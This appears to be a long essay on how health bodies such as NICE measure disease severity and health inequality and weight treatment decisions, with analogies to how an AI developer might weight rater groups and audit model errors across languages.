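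Past health matters most for people with lifelong disabilities. Lindemark, Norheim and Johansson (2014), in *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs*, ranked eight conditions by lifetime health and by proportional shortfall. (Norheim had chaired the commission that proposed the lifetime measure.) Deaf children without a cochlear implant had the least lifetime health, at 38.5 QALYs, and stroke patients had the second most, at 76.4. By proportional shortfall, the stroke patients were slightly worse off than the children, at 0.60 against 0.58. These figures imply absolute shortfalls of about 42 QALYs for the children and 10 for the stroke patients, so the absolute measure, like the lifetime one, ranks the children as worse off.

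It wouldn't agree if the disabled person were older. Take two people aged 60, each with a condition that leaves 9 of the 15 QALYs they could otherwise expect. One acquired it last month and the other was born with it. Both have an absolute shortfall of 6 QALYs and a proportional shortfall of 0.40. But if the condition sets quality of life at 0.6, the person born with it has had 36 QALYs so far and the other has had 60. People also dispute whether anyone should score a disabled person's life at 0.6, and those who have adapted to a disability might well object. Lindemark and colleagues found no studies that recorded patients' past quality of life, so they assumed that everyone, including the deaf children, had been in perfect health before treatment.

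### Poor people with mild illnesses

Suppose a woman of 30 lives in poverty and loses 1 of her 20 expected QALYs to mild eczema. Her absolute shortfall is 1 QALY and her proportional shortfall is 0.05, which put her near the bottom on either measure. A banker with the same eczema would score the same, even though the woman clearly has the worse life.

The shortfalls miss this because they describe a condition, not a person. Barra and colleagues note that officials normally assess how badly off patients are by the illness a treatment targets, but doubt that this captures the morally relevant sense of being worse off, even within medicine. A patient with cancer and diabetes might be much worse off than the severity of either disease suggests. Accounting for disadvantage beyond medicine requires separate data, such as England's index of deprivation for neighbourhoods, and a decision that a health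 service should use it. Sweden forbids officials to consider social position when they set priorities, and Norway's measure does not account for it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping health shortfall and social disadvantage apart. Treating eczema does not relieve poverty, and a health service that tried to compensate for every disadvantage would need to know a great deal about its patients' lives. But a body that measures only shortfall cannot claim to favour the worst off, because some of the people with the worst conditions are rich.

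### What to measure for a deployed model

An AI developer that wants to favour disadvantaged users has at least four measures to choose from:

- **Accuracy of representation** is how closely the model's account of a group's views matches what members say themselves. If 70% of a group hold a view and the model puts the figure at 40%, the error is 30 points.
- **Satisfaction** is the share of members who are content with the model's answers.
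- **Share of raters** compares a group's share of the raters with its share of the users.
- **Position in society** covers income, education and discrimination, whatever the model does.

In the following example, with invented figures, each measure identifies a different group as worst off.

| Group | Error about the group's views | Satisfied with answers | Share of raters ÷ share of users | In poverty |
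|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a small church | 30 points | 84% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Lawyers | 6 points | 60% | 1.2 | 1% |
| People over 75 | 8 points | 80% | 0.1 | 15% |
| Night cleaners | 10 points | 88% | 0.7 | 45% |

The model misdescribes the church members, but they are happy with its help on everything else. To detect the misdescription, the developer has to survey the members' opinions and compare them with the model's answers to the same questions. The developer also has to choose the questions. A model could describe a group's beliefs perfectly and still give its members bad medical advice.

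The lawyers are the least satisfied, perhaps because they notice small errors, while the cleaners are the most satisfied, perhaps because they expect little or have no other adviser to compare the model with. Barra and colleagues warn of the same problem in health economics, where relying on patients' own evaluations may discriminate against people who adapt well or are naturally cheerful. Satisfaction data also requires users to say which group they belong to, and it leaves out everyone who tried the model and gave up.

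People over 75 have a tenth as many raters as their share of users would justify. Representation among raters is the easiest measure to calculate, since the developer needs only its recruitment records and a reasonable estimate of who its users are. But it covers only who contributed to training, and four-fifths of users over 75 are satisfied with the resulting model. If their preferences resemble those of younger raters, they may have lost very little. A low share of raters is a good reason to check whether a group is worse off, but it is weak grounds by itself for giving the group extra weight.

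The cleaners are the most disadvantaged in society. Censuses and household surveys can establish this without any data from the model, but leaving out that data is also the measure's weakness. Like the poor woman with mild eczema, the cleaners are badly off in a way that has little to do with the product.

None of the four is a shortfall, but a developer could construct one. N would be the number of problems people could solve if the model served them as well as it serves its best-served users, and D the number they solve now. Suppose speakers of one language each ask the model 200 questions a year and get 150 useful answers, where English speakers would get 190. They lose 40 answers, or 21%. Speakers of a second language each ask 20 questions and get 8 useful answers, where English speakers would get 19, so they lose 11, or 58%. The first group has the larger absolute shortfall and the second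 has the larger proportional shortfall, so the two measures rank the groups differently, as they did the patients aged 30 and 70.

Ehlert's argument also applies here and supports the absolute measure. Anyone choosing for themselves would rather lose 11 useful answers than 40 of equal importance. However, N is hard to estimate. Life tables show how long people live without a disease, but nothing comparable shows how much people would use a better model. Speakers of the second language may ask only 20 questions because the answers are so bad, in which case their true loss is much larger than 11. A developer would have to survey people, including those who don't use the model, about what problems they have and where they take them.

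Averages can also mislead. Van de Wetering and colleagues point out that an illness that reduces a patient's health by 4% every day has the same shortfall as one that causes agony for two weeks a year and no symptoms otherwise. Similarly, a count of useful answers could give the same score to a model that is slightly clumsy in one language and a model that occasionally gives a lethal drug dose in another. The count therefore has to weight errors by how much they harm people.

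A developer must also decide whether to measure the gap between groups or how badly a group fares. *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* argues for the second approach in medicine, partly because a patient's illness shouldn't count as more severe just because other people's health has changed. If a developer measured the gap, an update that improved English answers and left Bengali ones unchanged would count as making Bengali speakers worse off, and making English answers worse would count as helping them. Measuring each group's level of service avoids both problems. The comparison with English speakers is still useful for setting N, since it shows what the technology can do, but the developer should hold that benchmark constant for a period rather than change it with every release.

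For default behaviour, the most defensible starting point is the absolute loss that the model's failures cause, measured by their consequences. Social position then matters because it affects how large those consequences are. Given the wrong deadline for a benefits claim, a lawyer might lose an afternoon and a cleaner a month's rent. A developer can take that difference into account without deciding that cleaners as such deserve more.

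## How a severity weight works and who bears its cost

A body that measures how much health patients stand to lose must still decide how much priority to give them. NICE does this with a severity weight, which multiplies the QALYs a treatment gains by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe enough, whoever has it. The weight doesn't increase the NHS budget, so the burden falls on the patients whose care the NHS funds less as a result.

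### From end of life to severity

NICE adopted its first routine weight in 2008. *NICE's new methods* recounts that critics had attacked NICE for rejecting several life-extending cancer drugs. The end-of-life weight multiplied QALYs by about 1.7 if patients had less than 24 months to live and the treatment extended life by at least three months. At first, the drug also had to be for a small group of patients. The rule gave no extra weight to treatments for people facing decades of severe disability.

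In proposing a replacement, NICE (2022) said it had no evidence that society values treatment at the end of life above other treatment, but did have evidence that society puts extra value on health gains in very severe disease. The new scheme, introduced in January 2022, uses both shortfall measures:

| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 12 QALYs | Under 0.85 |
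| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 0.95 |

NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight, so the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old compared earlier both get a weight of 1.2. The 30-year-old qualifies by losing 14 QALYs, and the 70-year-old by losing 90% of their expected remaining QALYs. If NICE used only one measure, one of them would get no extra weight.

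The weight rises abruptly at each cutoff, so each QALY gained counts for a fifth more if patients lose 12 QALYs to their condition, but gets no extra weight if they lose 11.9. Dabrafenib with trametinib, a drug combination for lung cancer, got no extra weight because the proportional shortfall was just under 0.85. NICE still recommended the combination, which would probably have qualified for extra weight under the end-of-life rule.

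### A treatment at £40,000 per QALY

Suppose a treatment adds one QALY and costs £40,000 more than current care. Without a weight, its cost per QALY is above NICE's current range of £25,000 to £35,000. With a weight of 1.2, the committee divides £40,000 by 1.2 and gets about £33,300, which is near the top of the range. With a weight of 1.7, the figure is about £23,500, which is low enough that the committee would normally say yes.

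Equivalently, the weight raises a limit of £35,000 to £42,000 at a weight of 1.2 and to £59,500 at 1.7. The patient still gains one QALY and the NHS still pays £40,000.

Other patients lose whatever the £40,000 would have bought them. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, they lose 1.33 QALYs, which a weight of 1.7 is enough to justify but a weight of 1.2 is not. But *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the NHS produces a QALY for about £13,000. At that figure, other patients lose 3.1 QALYs, and no weight in NICE's scheme would justify the treatment. Even with an unweighted drug at £25,000 per QALY, they would lose 1.9 QALYs for each one gained. The severity weight therefore adds to a loss that the threshold may already allow.

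The committee also applies the weight only to patients who gain from the new treatment. Some of the patients who lose out may be severely ill too, but NICE can't identify them, so it gives their losses a weight of 1. If those losses would have qualified for a weight of 1.2 on average, a weight of 1.2 for the new treatment would only put the two groups on equal terms.

### Keeping the average where it was

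NICE designed the bands to be "opportunity cost neutral", which meant matching the average weight per decision under the end-of-life rule. It first calculated shortfalls for 364 past decisions and later extended the set to 464, covering 2009 to 2021.

Under the old rule, 17.5% of these decisions received an extra weight of 0.7, for an average weight of about 1.12. Under the new bands, 29.3% would have received an extra 0.2 and 8.2% an extra 0.7, for an average of 1.116. The total extra weight would have been almost the same, but spread across more than twice as many decisions.

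That meant taking weight from some patients. Of the 81 decisions that had met the end-of-life criteria, 16 would have kept a weight of 1.7, 58 would have dropped to 1.2, and 7 would have lost their extra weight. Another 99 decisions that had received no extra weight would have gained some. If NICE had added these 99 and let the original 81 keep 1.7, the average weight would have risen to about 1.19, and the total extra weight would have grown by more than half. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) acknowledges that no design could have protected every existing beneficiary without raising costs, which NICE cannot do without the health department's agreement.

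A fixed total protects other patients mainly through politics. People with a named cancer have charities and manufacturers to speak for them, but the patients who lose out elsewhere in the NHS do not. If the total can grow, these unrepresented patients lose out whenever a new claim for extra weight succeeds, and they don't know they are involved. If the total is fixed, the losses fall on patients who already have extra weight, and they will notice.

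But a fixed total preserves the old burden without showing that it was right. NICE inherited its average from a rule it had already decided lacked support. It called the new weights pragmatic and has since commissioned research on what the public would choose.

### Evidence from 555 decisions

Wailoo and colleagues tested whether the average weight had stayed the same under the new scheme, comparing the 464 older decisions with 91 made under the scheme up to August 2024. NICE funded the study, employs four of its six authors, and gave them access to confidential appraisal data. The mean weight was 1.116 for the older decisions and 1.125 for the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of decisions with no extra weight was also similar, at 62.5% and 64.8%.

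The 1.116 is the average the older decisions would have had under the new bands. Their actual average, under the end-of-life rule, was 1.122. NICE treats the comparison of 1.122 with 1.125 as the proper test of neutrality, and the scheme passes that test.

In NICE's review, staff judged that 22 of the 91 newer decisions would have met the end-of-life criteria, a larger share than before. Under the old rule, the average weight for these decisions would have been about 1.169, although NICE thinks this estimate is more likely too high than too low. The new scheme gives roughly the same extra weight as the old one used to give, but about a quarter less than the old one would have given to the same drugs. The second comparison shows what changed for someone with terminal cancer. The first is better for the patients who lose out, because matching what the old rule would have given would let their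 losses grow whenever companies brought forward more end-of-life drugs.

Ninety-one decisions is also a small sample. The earlier *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* (Wailoo, 2024) found a mean weight of 1.103 across 68 decisions, and adding 23 more moved it to 1.125. NICE estimates that it would need over 400 new decisions to detect a difference of 0.05, which is 40% of all the extra weight in the scheme. The data are consistent with both neutrality and a fairly large departure from it.

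The age pattern is clearer. In every earlier decision with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs, patients were under 20 on average when treatment began. By about 62, even a healthy person has fewer than 12 discounted QALYs ahead, so older patients can in practice qualify only on the proportional measure. That measure averages around 0.55 for patients under 40 and peaks soon after 60. Under the end-of-life rule, the average age in qualifying decisions was 59. No group younger than 37 qualified, except babies and young children with spinal muscular atrophy, for one drug. The change moved weight towards children and young adults, but older patients can still qualify because the more favourable measure is used.

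The study's biggest weakness comes from NICE's definition of neutrality, which treats every decision as equally costly. Two drugs might each gain one QALY per patient, one for 500 patients and the other for 10,000. If the first gets a weight of 1.7 and the second a weight of 1, the average is 1.35. Swapping the weights leaves the average unchanged but applies the extra weight to 20 times as many QALYs, so other patients could lose far more. Neither NICE nor Wailoo and colleagues adjusted for patient numbers or spending. Roughly a third of the older decisions also had too little data to calculate a shortfall. Nobody had contested the shortfalls in the rest, whereas companies and committees do contest them now that money depends on them.

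### The companies' objection

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, thinks the bands are too strict. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) draws on companies' reports of 112 completed evaluations, just over half of the total. Of the 100 topics that could have received a weight, 72 received none. Companies said that 21 of the 62 cancer topics would have met the old end-of-life criteria.

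A drug whose severity weight drops from 1.7 to 1.2 needs a 29% lower cost per QALY to look as cost-effective as before. National Health Executive's *Severity modifier for NICE* reports that the charity Breast Cancer Now called the new scheme "pivotal" to the rejection of Enhertu, an advanced breast cancer drug available to patients in Scotland. NICE, NHS England and the manufacturers had failed to agree a price, so the charity's complaint could as easily be about the price as about the weight.

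NICE replied that the scheme is working as designed. Committees applied extra weight in 35% of decisions, compared with 18% under the old rule, and approved 20 of the 22 treatments that would probably have met the old criteria. Approvals have since risen further. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cancer* reports that 87.0% of decisions were positive up to September 2025, compared with 82.5% under the end-of-life rule. For advanced cancer, the share was 84.8%, compared with 69.1%. These figures leave out appraisals that ended because the company never submitted evidence. ABPI estimates that these make up about a fifth of NICE's programme, and some of those companies may not have submitted because they expected a rejection.

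The two sides also count differently. One appraisal topic can contain several decisions, for instance about different groups of patients. NICE averages over decisions and ABPI over topics, and the choice changes the answer:

| | Old rule, older cases | New bands, older cases | New bands, newer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per decision | 1.122 | 1.116 | 1.125 |
| Average per topic | 1.157 | 1.139 | 1.102 |

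All six figures come from NICE. The average extra weight has barely changed per decision but has fallen by about a third per topic. ABPI's own average is lower still, at 1.085, and ABPI compares it with 1.102, which it calls the average expected by design. In NICE's review, however, 1.102 is the observed average and the design implied 1.139, so ABPI has understated the shortfall it complains about. NICE has the better case for averaging per decision, because it built the scheme on decisions and committees make them one at a time, though neither decisions nor topics are a good proxy for money.

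ABPI also argues that neutrality is unnecessary. *Understanding medicines access* points out that a national agreement caps NHS spending on branded medicines, with companies paying back anything above the cap. If so, companies rather than patients would bear the cost of a more generous weight. This argument has some merit, but the rebate covers only the medicines, not the nurses, scans and clinic time that go with them. The cap is also negotiated, and Vallejo-Torres and colleagues note that the UK's 2025 trade deal with the United States affects the rebate scheme too. Because a future deal could loosen the cap, it is a weak reason to drop neutrality, which also protects patients.

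While the two sides argued over 1.2 and 1.7, NICE changed the unit these weights multiply. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NICE confirmed a new set of public valuations for states of health. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) estimates that the cost per QALY of cancer drugs will fall by a median of 12%. For drugs that treat other conditions and improve quality of life without extending it, the median is a rise of 59%, based on only 11 estimates. That rise would take a treatment from £25,000 per QALY to almost £40,000, and a severity weight of 1.2 would bring it back only to £33,000. The groups at risk include people with multiple sclerosis and ulcerative colitis. NICE expects that modest price cuts could offset much of the rise. The severity weight itself fell in just two of the 57 decisions tested, so the average weight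 can barely change while the new valuations cause large gains and losses for different groups of patients.

### Norway and the Netherlands

Norway and the Netherlands raise the threshold instead of adjusting the QALYs. The two methods are arithmetically equivalent, since dividing a cost by 1.7 gives the same verdict as multiplying the threshold by 1.7. The systems differ in how they measure severity and how many steps they use. *Appraising Drugs Based on Cost-effectiveness and Severity of Disease* (Tranvåg, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) describes a Norwegian system with six classes of absolute shortfall and a Dutch one with three thresholds that depend on proportional shortfall. The 30-year-old would therefore do better in Norway and the 70-year-old at least as well in the Netherlands, while England treats them alike.

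Tranvåg and colleagues also checked whether Norwegian officials followed their own rule. They identified 188 decisions on hospital drugs from 2014 to 2019, 73% of which were approvals, and had full information on 83 of the 188. Unusually, they obtained the confidential prices the state had negotiated. They then tested how well the cost per QALY predicted approval when calculated at public list prices, at negotiated prices, and at negotiated prices with an adjustment for severity.

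List prices did little to predict approval. Each extra $10,000 per QALY cut the odds of approval by 8% at list prices, 29% at negotiated prices and 32% after the severity adjustment. The severity-adjusted figure was 40% in 2018 and 2019, after Norway had formally adopted absolute shortfall. Most of the improvement in prediction came from using negotiated prices. The severity adjustment added a little, and by the study's own measure of fit it added more before the formal rule than after it. But among approved drugs, the link between severity and cost per QALY was much stronger in the later years, so the rule probably had some effect.

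Outsiders could not have worked this out. The researchers had to promise not to reveal individual prices or the government's thresholds, and public documents gave no clear reason for refusing three drugs that looked like good value. Three other drugs were approved at a very high cost because they treated rare diseases, a separate priority that severity classes don't capture. England at least publishes its weights and its range, though its prices are often secret too.

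### Who gets the benefit of a weight

A weight is meant to help severely ill patients, but some of the benefit can go to the company that sells the drug. Suppose a drug gains one QALY and NICE's limit is £30,000. With a weight of 1.7, the limit becomes £51,000. What happens next depends on the lowest price the company would accept:

- If it would accept £20,000, the NHS could have bought the drug without any weight. A company that knows the limit can now charge up to £51,000. The patients gain nothing from the weight, and the extra £21,000 costs other patients 0.7 QALYs at £30,000 each, or 1.6 at £13,000.
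- If it needs £40,000, the weight makes the sale possible, and the patients gain a QALY they would otherwise have missed.
- If it needs £60,000, the weight makes no difference.

The weight works as intended only in the middle case, and even then the company may charge more than it needs to. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues warn that companies will raise prices to meet a new threshold, and the same argument applies equally to a weight.

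Hard evidence is scarce because the prices are secret, but two findings are consistent with companies capturing part of a severity weight through higher prices. NICE cites the approval of 20 out of 22 end-of-life treatments as proof that cutting their weight did little harm. If that is right, some of those companies would presumably have accepted lower prices all along, and part of the old 1.7 weight was going to them. In Norway, approved drugs for severe diseases cost more per QALY, which could be because officials were generous to the very ill or because companies charged more where they knew officials would pay more.

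The 2026 threshold rise was larger than the average effect of the severity weights. It added £5,000 at each end of the range, or 25% at the bottom and 17% at the top, while the weights add about 12% on average, or some £3,700 on a limit of £30,000. Ministers made the rise in one step, as part of the trade deal, after NICE had spent years tracking the average weight to three decimal places so that other patients wouldn't lose out. The rise also increased the extra spending each weight allows, even if the average weight stayed the same. At the top of the range, a weight of 1.7 used to allow an extra £21,000 per QALY and now allows £24,500.

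Early reports mostly count the patients who would gain. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) covers an ABPI estimate from November. The losses are harder to see. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*, the government has budgeted for annual spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion by 2028/29. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra £1 billion a year taken from other NHS care would lead to the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs and 4,500 lives annually. That implies the NHS produces a QALY for about £8,300, well below their own figure of £13,000, so the estimate may be high. At £13,000, the loss would still be 77,000 QALYs.

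### A fixed total for a model

A developer that gives some raters more weight gives the others less, because only relative weights matter. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the best-fitting reward scores unchanged. Suppose the developer has 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them from Bengali speakers, whom the model serves badly, and it counts each of those 1.7 times. If the total stays at 100,000, every other comparison counts 0.92 times. To favour a second group later, the developer has to take weight from the Bengali speakers or from everyone else, and if it writes the weights as shares of a fixed total, it has to state which.

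However, the weights don't show the loss. In the earlier three-question example, the model gave the same answers for any minority weight between 1.33 and 8. NICE's average has a similar fault because it doesn't account for how many patients each decision affects. A developer would do better to describe the loss by its effect on users.

Suppose people ask a model 2 million questions a year about medicines in Bengali and 50 million in English. A change to the model cuts wrong answers in Bengali from 60 to 40 per thousand, which is 40,000 fewer mistakes a year, but raises them in English from 10 to 11 per thousand, which is 50,000 more. If the mistakes are equally harmful, the change is worth making only if the developer gives a mistake avoided in Bengali at least 1.25 times the weight of one caused in English. A developer using a severity weight of 1.2 would reject the change, and one using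 1.7 would accept it. The developer should publish the number of mistakes added in English alongside the number avoided in Bengali, because English speakers will never notice one extra mistake per thousand answers and have no other way to learn about it.

The developer might avoid the loss by paying for more Bengali comparisons. This is equivalent to raising the threshold, which a company is freer to do than NICE is, but the money still has to come from other uses. A firm that supplies raters and learns that the developer will pay 1.7 times the usual rate for Bengali may also charge that much for people it would have supplied for less, so spending on a group is a poor measure of what the group has gained.

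NICE's monitoring is a reasonable model for a later audit, apart from one flaw. NICE has promised to investigate if the cumulative average weight falls below 1.10 for two quarters running, but it has set no matching upper limit. The trigger protects severely ill patients and the companies that treat them, while the patients who lose out have no equivalent protection. A developer's audit needs triggers in both directions, for example if Bengali mistakes fail to fall below 45 per thousand or English mistakes rise above 11 per thousand.

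The developer should also choose the unit and the baseline before it sees any results, because NICE and ABPI reached very different results by averaging over different things. The baseline should be a model trained on the same data without the weights, since a comparison with last year's model would mix the effect of the weights with every other improvement. A developer can train this second model, at a cost, whereas NICE can't rerun its appraisals without its weights. The developer could also have pharmacists check thousands of answers in each language, a much larger sample than the 48 of these decisions NICE made in 2023. If it changes the test questions or the marking guide, it will have to score the old model again on the new version. Otherwise, it won't know whether patients asking in Bengali are better off or the test has just got easier.

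## Extra weight for social groups

A severity weight depends on the patient's condition, so a banker and a cleaner with the same cancer get the same weight, whether 1.2 or 1.7. A group weight would also take account of the patient's social group. If NICE counted each QALY 1.2 times when it went to someone from the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, treating a cleaner who lived there would count for more than treating a banker who lived elsewhere, even with the same illness, drug and benefit. NICE routinely applies severity weights, but its *Support document* (2025), part of the methods it published that May, rules out weighting costs or benefits by people's social characteristics. Its committees can still pay more for a treatment that reduces health inequality, but they judge how much more for each treatment individually.

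### Why NICE rejected fixed weights

NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) gives two reasons against using a single multiplier to add weight to health gains for disadvantaged people. Studies of how much extra value the public places on these gains have produced very different answers, and NICE isn't confident that more research would settle the matter. NICE also argues that inequalities vary too much from case to case. A disease might be more common in poor areas because of damp housing, or equally common everywhere but treated later where clinics are scarce. A single multiplier would treat both cases alike, even if the evidence were strong for one and thin for the other.

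Some of the people and organisations NICE consulted wanted explicit weights anyway. They argued that economists already have well-founded formulas for trading total health against equality, and that NICE could adopt temporary weights while it commissioned better research, as it had done with its quality-of-life values. NICE replied that it can't do its standard analysis without quality-of-life values, whereas an inequality analysis is optional and works without weights. That explains why NICE can wait for better research, but a committee that lets inequality affect its decision still has to decide how much it should count.

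One respondent argued that a flexible threshold is itself a hidden weight. A committee that would normally stop at £30,000 per QALY, but accepts £36,000 because a treatment reduces inequality, has counted each QALY 1.2 times. NICE denies that this amounts to a fixed weight, because the adjustment depends on the size and certainty of the effect, which groups it concerns and what caused the inequality. But a weight that varies is still a weight. Two committees could use 1.1 and 1.5 in similar cases, and unless they published the figures, nobody could ask why they differed. A fixed weight is cruder, but the people it disadvantages can see it and object.

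### How distributional cost-effectiveness analysis works

NICE offers its committees distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) rather than an extra weight for particular social groups. DCEA estimates how a treatment's health gains and opportunity costs are divided between social groups. For example, if a new treatment costs the NHS an extra £2.4 million, DCEA estimates how much health each group gains from the treatment and how much it loses because that money can't be spent on other care.

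1. The analyst divides the population into groups. NICE prefers five, ranked by the Index of Multiple Deprivation, which combines seven aspects of deprivation in a neighbourhood. A postcode is enough to place someone, though a poor person on a rich street ends up in the wrong group.
2. The analyst estimates how many QALYs each group gains. This depends on how many of its members have the disease, how many take up the treatment and how well it works for them. Suppose the groups gain 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 QALYs, from most to least deprived.
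3. The analyst converts the cost into health that other patients lose. At £30,000 per QALY, £2.4 million displaces 80 QALYs.
4. The analyst divides the 80 lost QALYs between the groups and subtracts each group's share from its gain.

NICE assumes by default that each group bears 20% of the loss, or 16 QALYs. It also asks for a "slight" gradient, in which the most deprived group bears 22% and the least deprived 18%, and a "moderate" gradient, in which those shares are 24% and 16%.

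| | Most deprived | Second | Third | Fourth | Least deprived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Net gain, equal losses | 14 | 9 | 4 | −1 | −6 | 20 |
| Net gain, slight gradient | 12.4 | 8.2 | 4 | −0.2 | −4.4 | 20 |
| Net gain, moderate gradient | 10.8 | 7.4 | 4 | 0.6 | −2.8 | 20 |

The population's net gain is 20 QALYs regardless of how the losses are divided. But the most deprived group does better than the least deprived by 20 QALYs when losses are equal, and by only 13.6 QALYs under the moderate gradient.

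When a treatment's benefits are more evenly spread, the assumption about who loses can determine whether inequality falls or rises. Suppose the gains are 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 QALYs, from the most to the least deprived group. If losses are equal, the most deprived group has a net gain of 6 QALYs and the least deprived a net gain of 2, so inequality falls. With the moderate gradient, the net gains are 2.8 and 5.2 QALYs respectively, so inequality rises.

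Nobody knows which assumption is right. NICE notes that some studies find heavier losses in deprived groups, which is plausible because people there are ill more often and depend more on whatever the NHS cuts back. Critics of those studies think bias has exaggerated the difference. Because of this uncertainty, NICE chose the equal split as a convention. If deprived groups actually lose much more, the convention makes new treatments look better for them than they are.

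The result also depends on the threshold used in the third step, and NICE asks for results at more than one. At £20,000 per QALY, the same £2.4 million displaces 120 QALYs, and the population loses 20 overall. If the losses fall equally on all groups, the most deprived group still gains 6 QALYs. To justify approving the treatment for that group's sake, a committee would have to count the group's QALYs at least 4.3 times as much as everyone else's. With the moderate gradient, the group gains only 1.2 QALYs, and the weight needed rises to 17.7. At £13,000 per QALY, the estimate that Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite, even the most deprived group loses about 7 QALYs if losses are equal.

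NICE also refuses to consider evidence that a treatment is cost-effective for a particular social group. A company therefore can't use DCEA to argue for funding a drug only in poor areas. If a committee raises its limit because a disease is concentrated among disadvantaged people, everyone with the disease benefits, including the rich.

### What committees have done with it

NICE received distributional analyses before it had rules for them, in two appraisals of exagamglogene autotemcel (exa-cel), Vertex's gene-editing therapy. The therapy treats two inherited blood disorders. In the UK, beta-thalassaemia mostly affects people of Pakistani, Indian and Bangladeshi origin, and sickle cell disease mostly affects people of Black African and Caribbean heritage.

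People with the severe form of beta-thalassaemia need a transfusion every three or four weeks. Vertex asked for a severity weight of 1.2, but it had discounted future health at 1.5% a year, which makes distant losses count for more. NICE records that, at the standard 3.5%, Vertex's figures gave an absolute shortfall of 9.51 QALYs and a proportional shortfall of 0.42. The weight required at least 12 or 0.85. The independent academic group's estimates were lower, at 3.78 and 0.17. The committee refused the weight, despite Vertex's complaint that the scheme discriminates against diseases that worsen gradually.

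Vertex also made a case based on inequality, presenting a DCEA as its main analysis, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE’s health inequalities modular update*. The committee didn't adopt a formula, but NICE reports that the committee raised the cost per QALY it would accept and tolerated more uncertainty in the evidence. Some of the more likely cost-per-QALY estimates were still too high for NICE to recommend routine use. The NHS instead offers exa-cel under managed access, which temporarily funds a treatment while researchers collect more data.

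The sickle cell appraisal took longer to reach a similar result. NICE's draft guidance, *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating severe sickle cell disease* (2024), described a higher limit as a "reasonable adjustment" for health inequalities and for the novelty of the treatment, but still did not recommend exa-cel. European Pharmaceutical Review's *NICE recommends gene therapy for severe sickle cell disease* reports that the final draft did recommend it, again through managed access.

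The sickle cell committee also addressed inequality without using a weight. Sickle cell disease causes attacks of severe pain, and the academic group wanted to count only those that led to a hospital admission, about 2.6 a year for each patient. Patients and doctors said that many people endure attacks at home because hospital staff have stigmatised or discriminated against them. According to NICE's final guidance, *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating severe sickle cell disease* (2025), the committee used 4.2 a year, which includes attacks treated without admission, and Vertex thought even that was probably too low. The higher figure gives the therapy about 60% more attacks to prevent. A committee can make this correction without deciding that anyone's health matters more, because it only has to recognise that discrimination has distorted the data.

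Companies have made little use of DCEA since the new methods came in. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) identifies two cases in the first 14 months in which a committee considered DCEA evidence, although NICE evaluates dozens of medicines a year. In both cases, the company used the same web-based tool to estimate how patients were spread across the five deprivation groups.

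The first was pembrolizumab with chemoradiation, for cervical cancer. The committee found that the analysis covered too broad a group of patients, explained few of its assumptions and didn't test them. But the committee had evidence that cervical cancer is more common and more deadly in deprived areas, so it accepted that the treatment could reduce inequality and that this could affect the threshold. NICE's review gives no figure for how much. For zanidatamab, a drug for cancer of the bile ducts and gallbladder, the committee saw no substantial difference between deprivation groups and concluded that the drug would have a negligible effect on inequality, partly because few people would receive it.

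That last consideration is awkward because a treatment for a small number of people can barely change inequality across England, however disadvantaged those people are. A test of population size, applied strictly, would also have counted against exa-cel.

NICE isn't worried that there have been few cases, because it intended the rules for exceptional circumstances and companies need time to gather data. But companies also choose whether to submit the evidence, and they have little reason to do so unless they expect the result to help.

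### Treatments that widen inequality

The voluntary system is most problematic for the other half of NICE's rule. To be consistent, a committee that can raise its limit for a treatment that substantially reduces inequality must also be able to lower it for one that substantially increases inequality. Some respondents called this essential because adjusting in only one direction would bias decisions and add to NHS costs. Others objected that lowering the limit would discourage innovation and deny patients medicines.

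Suppose the gains from the £2.4 million treatment were reversed, with 10 QALYs for the most deprived group and 30 for the least deprived. If the losses from funding it were shared equally, the most deprived group would lose 6 QALYs overall and the least deprived would gain 14. Rejecting the treatment would spare the most deprived group that loss, but the population would forgo a net gain of 20 QALYs. Because the money would stay in services that poorer patients use, rejection wouldn't be levelling down, in which some people lose and nobody gains. NICE's methods leave the committee to decide whether avoiding the loss is worth forgoing the 20 QALYs.

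Companies are unlikely to volunteer evidence that their drugs widen inequality. NICE says it is investigating how to identify such treatments without too much extra work. Until it can, the rule will mostly work in companies' favour.

### Pharmac's ethnicity criterion

New Zealand's medicines funding agency, Pharmac, went further than NICE allows and named ethnic groups in its rules. In February 2021 it began paying for empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that also protects the heart and kidneys, and it added a similar drug, dulaglutide, that September. According to Pharmac's *Decision to fund two new medicines for type 2 diabetes*, patients had to have type 2 diabetes that another drug had failed to control. They also had to meet one of five conditions:

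- Māori or Pacific ethnicity
- existing heart disease
- a 15% or higher risk of heart disease within five years
- diabetes diagnosed in childhood or early adulthood
- diabetic kidney disease

This was another way to qualify rather than a multiplier. A Māori patient still had to have poorly controlled diabetes, but didn't have to prove a high risk of complications. Pharmac had never used ethnicity in such criteria. It added ethnicity after respondents to a consultation pointed out that access to the heart and kidney tests was also unequal. A rule based on test results would therefore exclude people the health system had failed to test.

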